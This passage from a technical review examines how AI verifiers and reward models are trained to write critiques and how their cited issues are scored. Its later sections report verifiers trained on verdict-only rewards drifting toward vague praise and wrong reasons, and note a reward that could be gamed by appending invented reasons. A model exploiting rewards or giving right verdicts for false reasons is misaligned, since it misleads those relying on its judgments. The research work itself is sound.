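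Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, combined the two. A reward model is a verifier whose score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers usually train one on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. If *r* is the score, *y*⁺ the preferred response and *y*⁻ the rejected one, the preference loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+, c^+) - r(x, y^-, c^-)\big)$$

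where σ is the sigmoid function. The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher. An ordinary reward model leaves out the critiques $c^+$ and $c^-$. Ankner and colleagues trained theirs in three steps:

1. A large teacher model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, chose the better of two responses to each prompt and wrote a critique of each. A smaller Llama 3 model learned to reproduce these critiques.
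2. The smaller model then wrote its own critiques of the same responses, and these replaced the teacher's in the training data.
3. The researchers added a new output layer, which reads the response and the critique and gives a number. They trained the whole model on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}$, where the second term is the next-token loss on the model's own critiques.

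The critique loss stays in the last step so that the model does not forget how to write critiques while it learns to score. The best λ was 1.25 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model. In the published formula, the critique loss is a sum over all the tokens, so values near 1 do not mean that critique and score counted about equally.

RewardBench tests whether the verifier gives the better response the higher score in each of 2,985 pairs. The verifier was more accurate than an ordinary reward model, by 4.65 percentage points for the smaller model and 5.84 points for the larger one. The gain was smaller when the verifier's scores were used to pick the best of 16 responses. The chosen responses' win rate against another model's answers was 1.84 points higher for the smaller model and 0.89 points higher for the larger one.

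Scoring a response several times, with a new critique each time, and averaging the scores helped little. With up to 16 critiques, only the reasoning category improved, by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. Within that category, the smaller model gained consistently only on solutions of one or two sentences. On longer solutions, its accuracy fell once it averaged more than eight critiques. Averaging did not help TRACT either.

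### Whose critiques to train on

When Ankner and colleagues skipped the step that replaces the teacher's critiques and trained the output layer on them, accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller model and 3.03 for the larger. The smaller model was then about one point worse than a reward model that writes no critiques.

The reason is that the output layer is trained on critiques from a 405-billion-parameter model, but in use it has only those of an 8-billion-parameter model. Chiang and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch in a verifier trained on GPT-4's critiques. Its scores for the training examples were typically off by 0.12 points when it was given GPT-4's critique and by 0.63 when it was given its own. They then had this verifier write new critiques for all the training examples, and fine-tuned the original model again on those. The typical error became 0.45 with either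 the training critiques or newly written ones. The relevant comparison is with 0.63, because the verifier doesn't have GPT-4's critiques in use. On the test sets, the correlation rose from 0.556 to 0.650.

The two studies started the last round of training from different models. Ankner and colleagues continued from the model that had learned from the teacher's critiques. Chiang and colleagues tried the same, but the correlation was only 0.515, so they went back to the original model.

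Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used no stronger teacher in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*. In their method, Critic-RM, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model first writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. A pair of responses stays in the training data only if the response people preferred has the higher average score. The same model then improves the remaining critiques, either by summarising each response's ten or by rating them and keeping the best two.

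Yu and colleagues noticed that the two losses need different amounts of training. A model learns to write critiques better from several varied examples per response, but reward models often overfit after one pass through the data. They therefore used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} + \big(1 - \lambda(t)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$$

with a weight that depends on the training step *t*. In their main experiment there were two passes. During the first, λ was 1, so the model learned only to write critiques. During the second, λ fell steadily from 1 to 0.1.

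Accuracy on RewardBench was 90.5% with rated critiques and 89.6% with summaries, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary reward model. Keeping the weight constant or reversing the schedule to learn scoring first gave worse results. More than two passes did not improve results further. Training on unfiltered pairs also lowered accuracy, especially on difficult chat questions. However, removing the noisy pairs helped the ordinary reward model too, so some of Critic-RM's lead may come from cleaner preference data rather than critiques.

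Yu and colleagues also retrained Critique-out-Loud on their own data and base model. It reached 87.6%, only 1.2 points above the ordinary reward model, so its original gains did not fully carry over to a stronger starting point. Critiques seem to help most when labels are scarce. With a tenth of the training data, the ordinary reward model fell to 81.5%, while Critic-RM stayed above 87%.

### Written feedback first, labels second

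A developer can also avoid mixing the losses by training in stages. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* with a verifier called Math-Minos. They first trained it on 30,000 examples to write feedback on each step of a solution, then trained it as a discriminative verifier on right-or-wrong labels alone. In use it outputs only a number, so it takes no more compute to run than any other discriminative verifier.

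GPT-4 wrote the feedback. On its own, it judged only 59.7% of the steps correctly in MATH, a set of competition problems, so the researchers gave it the correct label for each step and asked it only to explain the label. On grade-school problems, a verifier trained on labels alone judged 85.9% of final answers correctly. Adding feedback that GPT-4 wrote without the correct labels raised this to 86.2%, and adding feedback it wrote with them raised it to 88.1%.

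Both stages helped. In a separate comparison on the same task, the full method reached 88.0%, compared with 85.7% for labels alone and 82.8% for written feedback alone. The verifier that only wrote feedback sometimes marked a step incorrect but the whole solution correct. Math-Minos also handled the flaw in the labels that Cobbe and colleagues had noted better, catching 92% of solutions that reached the right answer through wrong steps, compared with 74% for the verifier trained on labels alone.

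The benefit was modest when the verifier chose among 256 solutions. The share of problems solved rose from 86.2% to 87.3% on the grade-school set and from 35.9% to 37.4% on MATH. When the feedback came from Mistral-7B, the model the verifier was built on, the results were worse than with no feedback.

This need not contradict the finding that a verifier should train on its own critiques. Math-Minos uses no critique when it scores, so there is no mismatch between training and scoring to avoid, and the quality of the feedback is what matters. Unlike Mistral-7B, Ankner and colleagues' model had also learned from a strong teacher before it wrote its own critiques.

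A verifier trained in stages may lose the ability to cite issues. Chiang and colleagues trained a verifier first on critiques and scores, then on only the squared error of the score. It began to write rambling critiques that often never reached a score. A verifier that has to report issues when it is used therefore needs some critique loss until the end of training.

In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) train a verifier for edited images with both losses throughout, but use only its score layer when it judges images. GPT-5 wrote 200,000 critiques for the training data. These critiques mark the edited regions with coordinates and discuss each one. The loss is (1 − α) times a preference loss plus α times the critique loss. Accuracy on an image-editing benchmark rose from 79.2% at α = 0 to 83.2% at 0.3 and 85.1% at 0.7, then fell to 84.7% at 0.9.

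The researchers also varied the text while keeping the images and preference labels the same:

| Text in the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| Neutral descriptions of the images | 82.3% |
| GPT-5's critiques, shuffled among the examples | 68.3% |
| Critiques by GPT-5 without access to the score | 84.0% |
| Critiques by GPT-5 with access to the score | 85.1% |

About half of the gain comes from learning to describe the images, and the rest from learning to evaluate them. The shuffled critiques show that the text has to be about the right example. The verifier neither writes critiques before scoring nor receives them as input, so these results concern only what it learns from critiques during training.

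### Right score, wrong issue

Critic-RM's filter treats a critique as good if its score agrees with the human preference. One of Ankner and colleagues' examples shows how this can fail. The problem asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The correct answer is −2, but the rejected solution contains a sign error and gives −1. The 8-billion-parameter model's critique misses the error, calls −1 the only valid solution, and mostly criticizes the solution for not explaining the quadratic formula well enough. Yet the model scores this solution lower than the correct one, so a filter based only on which solution scored higher would keep the critique. The verifier would then learn to overlook sign errors and complain about missing explanations.

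The filter is weakest when a critique ends in a single yes/no verdict, which is easy to get right by luck. If the critique must give a correct verdict on each of five steps, guessing has only a 1 in 32 chance of success.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of filter. A reasoning model wrote critiques that judged every step of mathematical solutions whose steps people had already labelled. One training set contained 65,000 critiques whose judgements matched the human label at every step. The other contained 128,000 critiques selected only for a correct final verdict. The verifier trained on the second set was substantially worse, despite having about twice as many examples.

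Step labels can be used to check where a critique locates an error, but not whether it explains the error correctly. In the solution to x(x² − 1) = 3x, a critique could correctly mark step 3 as wrong but give the reason as an arithmetic slip that isn't there. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious critiques may remain in their data.

In TRACT, Chiang and colleagues keep every critique but replace the model's score with the true one, so a critique that supports a 2 can be followed by a 5 in the training data. This made the scores more accurate on average, but it may also teach a verifier to give scores that don't reflect the problems it has just described. A user who relies on the cited issues would then be worse off, even with a more accurate score.

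### From weighted losses to weighted rewards

Critique-out-Loud and Critic-RM date from 2024 and used Llama 3 models. Their joint losses still appear in newer work such as Joint Reward Modeling, but many recent verifiers are trained mostly with reinforcement learning. GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, so 300 other tokens no longer dilute the score's training signal, but a reward based only on the score doesn't check the critique.

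*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore gives weights to several rewards:

$$R = \lambda_{\text{out}} R_{\text{out}} + \lambda_{\text{crit}} R_{\text{crit}} + \lambda_{\text{fmt}} R_{\text{fmt}}$$

The verifier writes its own rubric for comparing two responses, judges them on each criterion and names the better one. The reward $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the final choice matches the preference label and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{crit}}$ depends on the criteria the verifier wrote, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ encourages well-formed output. An additional loss trains the verifier to learn from a copy of itself that has access to a reference rubric. In use, the verifier works without that rubric.

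*EnGRICH* similarly turns human critiques into reusable criteria, rather than only training the verifier to imitate them. A model trained on these criteria then rewards the verifier's critiques, including those for examples where people supplied only a preference.

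## How is a cited issue judged right or wrong?

The usual check compares a verifier's cited issues with reference issues that human experts marked in the same work. Suppose the experts marked two problems in the solution to x(x² − 1) = 3x: the division by x at step 3 and the missing root −2 at step 5. A verifier gives the verdict "invalid" and cites steps 3 and 4. But step 4 contains only the true claim that 2 satisfies x² = 4.

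Precision (*P*) is the share of the cited issues that match a reference issue. Recall (*R*) is the share of the reference issues that the verifier found. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

All three are 1/2 here, but other measures give the same output full marks:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Right |
| First wrong step | Right |
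| Precision | 1/2 |
| Recall | 1/2 |
| Precision and recall, accepting steps that are off by one | 1 and 1 |

A reward for cited issues needs to measure both precision and recall. Rewarding recall alone would teach a verifier to object to everything, because citing every step gives a recall of 1. If only precision were rewarded, the verifier would learn to cite only the issue it is surest of, since a single correct citation gives a precision of 1.

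### Matching steps

The simplest test covers only the first error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level. For each solution, a verifier must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. The researchers ignored later steps because their correctness is debatable. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2 and then does valid algebra with that value, experts can disagree about whether the algebra is wrong. The verifier that cites steps 3 and 4 would get full marks on this test, although one of its two issues is false.

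ProcessBench also reports an "F1", but defines it differently, as the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. A verifier that rejects every solution scores 0 overall because its accuracy on correct solutions is 0.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark than ProcessBench. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Experts labelled all 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong. The main measure, balanced F1, is again a harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct items and on incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. GPT-5 scored 85.8 for labelling every step, 89.5 for judging whole solutions, and 69.7 for naming the first wrong step. Judging whole solutions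 is the easiest task because a verifier that misidentifies the error in a flawed solution still gets the verdict right.

Weak verifiers accepted nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B had an average accuracy of 54.3% over correct and incorrect steps, but a balanced F1 of only 18.4. These figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones.

Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. Under that rule, step 4 of the example would probably be wrong too, because it uses the equation from step 3. The verifier's precision would then rise from 1/2 to 1 and its recall from 1/2 to 2/3, even though its output stayed the same.

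Scores for labelling steps have moved little since. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured 85.3 for GPT-5.4 with the original prompt, and 83.9 with a prompt that asks for a description, location, severity and evidence for each issue. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 73.7. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, reached 82.3 after discussing their findings, at about a sixth of the cost of Opus. Stronger models have come out since these tests. The scoring uses only the location of an issue, so a verifier that flags the right step gets full credit even if its explanation is false.

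*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) adds a stricter measure, the share of proofs in which the verifier finds every reference error. The stricter measure matters for repairing a proof, because the proof stays invalid until every error is fixed.

Exact matching is harsh when a piece of work has hundreds of steps, as the logs of AI agents often do. Experts may also mark different steps for good reasons. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the earliest step that led a run astray from the decisive step, whose correction would have prevented the failure. Some researchers therefore accept near misses. *SIRCA* (2026) counts a predicted step $\hat{j}$ as right if it is at most one step from the marked step $j^{\star}$:

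$$|\hat{j} - j^{\star}| \le 1$$

*StepFinder* (2026) reports results for windows of one to five steps in each direction. Widening the window never lowers accuracy, so scores with different windows are not comparable. In a five-step solution with an error at step 3, a tolerance of one step accepts three of the five possible guesses. It also counts the false claim about step 4 as a match for the missing root at step 5, as in the last row of the table. Tolerance makes more sense for long logs than for short proofs.

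### One complaint, one match

Now suppose a verifier writes only "The solution loses valid roots", which is true of both reference issues. If this complaint is allowed to match both, the verifier's precision and recall are both 1. A verifier that explains the division by zero but overlooks −2 would have a recall of only 1/2, so it would score lower than the vague one.

One-to-one matching prevents this. Each cited issue can match at most one reference issue, and each reference issue at most one cited issue. The vague complaint now has a recall of 1/2. The rule also stops a verifier from raising its precision by repeating one correct issue in different words, because only one version can count as a match.

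For text, a program has to decide when two marked passages, or spans, match. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, compared three rules. The spans must be identical, or any overlap earns full credit, or overlap earns partial credit. They recommend partial credit with one-to-one matching:

$$P = \frac{1}{|\hat{S}|}\sum_{(\hat{s},s)\in M}\frac{|\hat{s}\cap s|}{|\hat{s}|} \qquad R = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(\hat{s},s)\in M}\frac{|\hat{s}\cap s|}{|s|}$$

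Here $\hat{S}$ is the set of cited spans, *S* the set of reference spans and *M* the set of matched pairs, chosen to give the highest F1. Vertical bars denote the number of spans in a set or characters in a span. In one of the paper's examples, the text is "The quick brown fox jumps" and the reference errors are "The", "quick" and "fox". A verifier cites "The quick" and "fox". The program pairs "The quick" with "quick", which accounts for five of the nine characters in the cited span, so precision is (5/9 + 1)/2 = 7/9. Recall is 2/3 because "The" is unmatched. Without one-to-one matching, recall would be 1.

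One-to-one matching alone doesn't stop a verifier from marking too much. Suppose it raises a single objection to steps 1 to 5. If any overlap earns full credit, its precision is 1, its recall 1/2 and its F1 0.67, higher than the 0.5 for citing steps 3 and 4. With partial credit, measured in steps rather than characters, precision falls to 1/5 and F1 to 0.29. Perrella and colleagues found the same weakness in real data, where lengthening the spans that models had cited raised scores under the any-overlap rule. Requiring identical spans was too strict, because adding even a few characters brought scores close to zero.

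Another option, used in *HiMATE* (2025), is to accept a match only if the overlap covers a minimum share of both spans. With a threshold of 50%, "go back to the lab" matches "back to the lab tomorrow", but an objection to all five steps does not match an error at step 3.

Results also depend on how researchers combine them across translations. Between 19% and 77% of the translations in Perrella and colleagues' test sets had no reference errors. On these, a verifier gets an F1 of 1 if it cites nothing and 0 if it cites even one error, so averaging F1 over translations favours verifiers that cite few errors. When the researchers deleted some of the models' cited errors at random, this average went up. They recommend pooling the spans from all translations before computing precision and recall. One system that ranked first of 13 by the average ranked last with pooling.

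Even people score low on these measures. With partial credit and pooling, human annotators had F1 scores of 28 to 44 out of 100 when graded against other annotators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 26 to 40 on the same sets.

### Finding errors and ranking translations

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verifiers that find errors well also rank translations well. The study used 300 English passages with two Russian translations each. Three professional linguists independently marked the errors in every translation. Two served as references and the third as a human baseline. The study used one-to-one matching, gave full credit for an overlap of at least one character, and pooled the spans. For ranking, it measured how often each evaluator picked the better of the two translations.

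| Evaluator | Recall | Precision | F1 | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 75.3 |
| xCOMET-XXL, trained on marked errors | 18.3 | 36.4 | 24.3 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4, older prompt | 24.6 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4, new prompt | 51.5 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4.1, new prompt | 51.7 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, new prompt | 45.0 | 51.2 | 47.9 | 74.7 |
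| Three models, combined reports | 60.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 69.3 |

The new prompt is short and includes two worked examples that several experts had agreed on. The three models that used it have nearly the same F1, but their ranking accuracy ranges from 61.0 to 74.7. The combined reports have the best F1 but rank less accurately than Gemini alone. Showing a model both translations at once improved or matched its ranking accuracy but did not improve F1. So a model that finds errors well does not necessarily rank translations well. One reason, as Perrella and colleagues point out, is that an invented error can offset a missed one of the same severity, leaving the score unchanged.

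The table doesn't show that prompting beats training, because xCOMET dates from 2023 and the prompted models are much newer. Juraska and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Gemma 3 to list errors, and Perrella and colleagues found that it came second of 13 systems on translations from 2025. Its F1 was 20.6, compared with 22.4 for the much larger Qwen3 235B and 19.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Whether the models score as well as the experts depends on the matching rule. When any overlap counted as a match, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 both had a higher F1 than the third expert. With partial credit, the precision of the single models fell by 14 to 20 points, because they marked longer spans than the experts did, while the third expert's fell by only 5.7 points. The expert's F1 was then about 40, compared with 39.6 for Gemini and 36.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

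The choice of rubric also changes the balance between precision and recall. In *Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a longer list of error types led a model to find more real errors but also to report more false ones. The researchers therefore trained small classifiers to choose the rubric for each translation. One selects up to three broad categories, such as accuracy or fluency. Another predicts whether the translation has any errors, and the process stops if it probably has none. Otherwise, the model starts with a short list of specific error types and gets a longer one only if a further classifier predicts that it will help.

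With Qwen3-8B, this method reached an F1 of 33.8 for Chinese-to-English translation, higher than the same model reached without a detailed rubric. This F1 is calculated word by word, so it isn't comparable with Popov and colleagues' F1. Recall was close to 70%, which implies a precision of about 22%, meaning that nearly four in five of the words the model marked were not part of a reference error.

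### Type, severity and meaning

A verifier can find the right place and still be wrong about the problem. In *FEANEL*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could identify the problem by giving them the location and correction of each error in 1,000 school essays and asking them to choose one of 29 error types, rate the severity from 1 to 5 and explain the error. Gemini 2.5 was the best model at choosing types, agreeing with the experts on 72% of the errors in elementary-school essays and 76% in secondary-school ones. Teachers who had not worked on the labels reached 80% and 77% on a smaller sample.

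Graders agree even less about severity. The teachers' ratings differed from the reference by an average of 0.99 points for the elementary essays and 0.72 for the secondary ones, compared with 0.68 and 0.60 for OpenAI's o1. In Popov and colleagues' study, the third expert found 65.3% of the major errors (severity 4 or 5), but only 54.0% when a match also required that expert to have rated the error at least 3. An issue reward that requires the exact severity would therefore penalise many reasonable judgements. Some translation competitions give half credit when the location matches but the severity does not.

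Explanations are the hardest part to check automatically. Ye and colleagues compared them with the experts' explanations using BLEU, which scores the overlap in word sequences from 0 to 100. The best model scored about 3 and the teachers about 5. Two people can explain the same error in almost entirely different words, so shared wording is a poor test of whether an explanation is right.

A language model can instead judge whether two descriptions mean the same problem. Suppose a verifier reports at step 5 that the root x = 0 is missing. Step matching would count this as finding the reference issue at step 5, even though that issue concerns −2. Comparing meanings would match the report to the reference issue about the division at step 3. It should also reject an invented arithmetic error at step 3, which step matching would accept.

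Popov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 match the cited errors to the reference errors by meaning, even where the spans differed. With this matching, the third expert's F1 rose from 45.5 to 53.1, and the single models scored between 51.7 and 54.1. But GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested, so it may have favoured descriptions like its own.

Checking the meaning can also lower scores. For mathematical proofs, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that the average balanced F1 fell by 9.0 points when a model checked the reasons and locations as well as the verdict. Rationale Consistency, which measures how well a verifier's reasons agree with human ones, also depends on comparing meanings. Mistakes by the model that compares meanings affect all such measures. The measures also still need one-to-one matching, because a statement such as "the solution loses valid roots" can match two issues in meaning.

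### Real issues that the reference lacks

All these measures count a cited issue as false if the experts didn't mark it, even when it is real. This effect can be large. Popov and colleagues compared their experts' marks with those from a 2025 translation competition, whose annotators took about 68 seconds per passage, while the experts took a median of 14 minutes. The competition's annotations contained only 12.3% of the errors that the experts had marked in the same translations. One-to-one matching is symmetric, so if the competition's annotations were the reference, the experts' precision would be about 12%.

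Part of the gap comes from different instructions, since the experts also marked very small errors. But a verifier rewarded for precision against such sparse references would learn not to report most of the errors that experts would mark. Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 39.3 without examples, 37.0 with examples from the competition's annotations, and 44.8 with two examples that experts had carefully agreed on.

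One remedy is to pool the marks of several annotators. If two experts each list the same number of errors and 45% of them match, the pooled list is about one and a half times as long as either expert's list. A verifier then gets credit for finding an error that only one expert noticed. But pooling also keeps each expert's mistakes and personal preferences, and the verifier loses recall if it does not repeat them. Pooling is also expensive, since Popov and colleagues put the cost of one professional pass at about $4.90 per translation, and each additional expert adds that much again.

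Adjudication resolves annotators' disagreements into a single judgment. Zheng and colleagues assigned three experts to each solution and added up to two more until three agreed on the first wrong step. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed, so the benchmark contains the clearer cases. Pandit and colleagues used three rounds of review, and the work took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. In *TrajAudit* (2026), two annotators discussed coding agents' errors until they agreed. They then corrected the marked step and let the agent continue from there, which tests whether the step contributed to the failure. This test provides stronger evidence than agreement, but it is possible only for work that can be rerun.

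Experts can also review the verifier's claims directly. They then need to decide only whether each cited issue is real, so a gap in the reference no longer matters. Jiang and colleagues, for example, had experts check the errors that TIGERScore cited. Direct review measures precision but not recall, because it does not show what the verifier missed. Reviewers may also be too easily persuaded. Popov and colleagues had experts mark errors, read a report by the combined models, and then revise their marks. The average rose from 5.60 errors per translation to 7.04. Some of the additions may be real errors that the experts had missed, and others may be claims they would have rejected if they had thought of them on their own, but the study did not check.

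The larger problem is that every new output needs a new review. Suppose a verifier trained with GRPO writes eight critiques for each of 10,000 solutions and cites three issues in each critique. At one minute per issue, experts would need 4,000 hours to review a single pass through the data. People can review issues to test a finished verifier, but to reward issues this way during training, developers need a model to do the reviewing.

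## What happens to the cited issues when only the verdict is rewarded?

A score-only reward is the same whether a verifier cites a real error or an invented one, as in the four judgements of x(x² − 1) = 3x. In experiments from 2026, training with such a reward usually made the cited issues worse rather than leaving their quality unchanged, even while the verdicts improved.

These experiments use pairwise verifiers that write their reasons before the verdict. Some reasons are cited issues, such as a miscalculation in one response, while others are vague praise.

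### A checklist of human reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Alibaba's Qwen team and its university partners measured how well a verifier's reasons match those of human annotators. The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared pairs of responses and explained their preferences in free text. GPT-5 split these explanations into atomic reasons, each stating one specific problem, and dropped vague statements, duplicates and points on which the annotators contradicted each other. The researchers instructed it not to add its own judgements.

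In one example, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Three annotators commented on two replies, and GPT-5 extracted three reasons from their remarks, all problems with the first reply. That reply suggests without evidence that Geoffrey Howe called himself "mesmerized" by Thatcher, never directly rejects the hypnosis claim, and digresses into the difference between metaphorical and literal statements. GPT-5 discarded the remark that the second reply was better because it was "less subjective".

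The resulting benchmark has 1,000 pairs of responses with three to seven reasons each. The researchers checked 93 of the lists of reasons by hand and found that they reflected the original remarks.

A procedure called MetaJudge then compares the verifier's reasons with the human ones. A language model gives each match a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for a reason that is too vague to locate the problem and 1 for one that fully captures it. Matching is one-to-one. The measure, Rationale Consistency, is

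$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

where *N* is the number of pairs, $S_k$ the highest total match score for pair *k*, and $|H_k|$ the number of human reasons for that pair. This is recall with partial credit. Every verifier has to list the same number of reasons, for instance five, so it can't raise its score by listing more. A false reason costs it only the place that a correct one could have taken.

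### Same verdict, different reasons

In another example, a user wants ads of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, built on the idea that playing a game in advance relieves stress. The annotators preferred response B. So did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, but their reasons differed:

| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit these ads | Missed | Missed |
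| A goes over 100 characters | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |

o3-mini instead praised B for its emojis, its clear labels and its heading, which promises ads under 100 characters. It did not notice that A breaks the limit. Both models get full marks for the verdict, but o3 matched three of the four human reasons and o3-mini none.

Over the whole benchmark, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested reached only about 0.4. The researchers do not report how well one annotator's reasons match another's, so it is unclear how much higher a verifier could score. The low agreement among human annotators of translations suggests that the highest achievable score may be well below 1.

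The researchers call a right verdict for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term normally means that a model pretends to be aligned during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Nothing in o3-mini's answer points to such a strategy, and the experiments do not test for one.

The comparison also doesn't show what a score-only reward does, because o3 and o3-mini differ in many ways besides their training rewards. To find out, the researchers trained the same models with two different rewards.

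### Rewarding the reasons as well

The verifier lists its reasons from most to least important and then gives its verdict. The reward for the reasons is their average precision:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P_k\, m_k$$

Here *n* is the number of reasons listed, $m_k$ is 1 if the *k*-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first *k* reasons that match. Suppose there are four human reasons, and the verifier matches three of them in a list of five:

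| Places of the matching reasons | Average precision |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75 |
| 1, 2, 4 | (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69 |
| 3, 4, 5 | (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36 |

The reward therefore favours putting the annotators' reasons first, but it does not penalise false reasons listed after the last match. In the first row, the verifier would still get 0.75 if it added ten invented reasons to the end of its list. The researchers did not limit the number of reasons during training, so adding guesses at the end could raise a verifier's reward but never lower it.

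The combined reward is the average precision if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, even when the reasons are perfect. A right verdict with no matching reasons also gets a reward of 0.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 with GRPO, once with the combined reward and once with the score-only reward, keeping everything else the same. They tested the verdicts on RM-Bench, which measures whether a verifier detects subtle errors regardless of style, and on JudgeBench, which has difficult pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

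| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | Score-only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| 14 billion parameters | Combined | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| 30 billion parameters | Score-only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| 30 billion parameters | Combined | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Rewarding correct reasons improved the verdicts too. The larger model improved most on JudgeBench's code problems, where its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 95.2%. Its accuracy on JudgeBench's mathematics problems stayed at 82.1%.

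The reasons themselves moved in opposite directions under the two rewards:

| Training | Rationale Consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale Consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Score-only reward | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Combined reward | 0.37 | 0.25 |

On the creative-writing set, which has 207 pairs and different annotators, the combined reward prevented a decline but brought little improvement. Some of the gain on HelpSteer3 may therefore come from learning what its annotators tend to mention.

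The researchers also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The verifier then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, which is unsurprising, since that reward did not depend on the verdict. They report no figures for this run.

### How the reasons degrade

During training, the verifier learned to pick the preferred response about equally often under both rewards. But under the score-only reward, the quality of its reasons fell steadily and ended about 24% below that of the verifier trained with the other reward. The researchers think that careful checking takes effort and adds little to the chance of a right verdict, so the verifier gradually relies more on cues that take less effort.

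DeepSeek-R1 labelled each reason with any flaws it had. The largest change was in one-sided praise, where a reason praises one response without comparing it to the other. Its share rose from 17.76% before training to 61.97% under the score-only reward. Reasons that concern only format, length or tone also became more common, as did claims too vague to check.

Under the combined reward, one-sided praise fell to 0.05%. Part of this drop is probably because GPT-5 had kept only the remarks about problems from the human reasons, so a verifier rewarded for matching them learns to criticise instead of praise. That can't explain the rise under the score-only reward, which didn't use the remarks.

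One pair of responses shows how much the cited issues can worsen. A user asks how to stop futurize, a tool that converts old Python code, from adding certain imports. Responses A and B each recommend a command-line option that is wrong or undocumented. Before training, the verifier questioned only B's option. After score-only training, it praised A for using the tool's "actual" option. After training with the combined reward, it objected to both options.

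The reasons also mattered when the researchers used each verifier to train another model. They started from a lightly fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested the trained models on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests. On creative writing, the score rose from 41.1% to 62.0% with the score-only verifier and to 69.1% with the other. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, but the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers suggest that creative-writing prompts contain requirements, such as word limits, that a superficial judge overlooks.

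### Does the critique name the decisive reason?

In a second test, reported in *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) first compared two verifiers, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose verdicts on HelpSteer3 were almost equally accurate (74.7% and 74.1%). They used each one as the judge in training another model. The model kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but with RRM-32B its answers got worse even though its reward also rose.

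The difference, they argue, lies in how often each verifier is right for the wrong reasons. They call this spurious correctness:

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{right verdicts with wrong reasons}}{\text{all right verdicts}}$$

On HelpSteer3, it was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. In one illustration, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The verifier correctly prefers the kinder response, but only because that response has a bulleted list.

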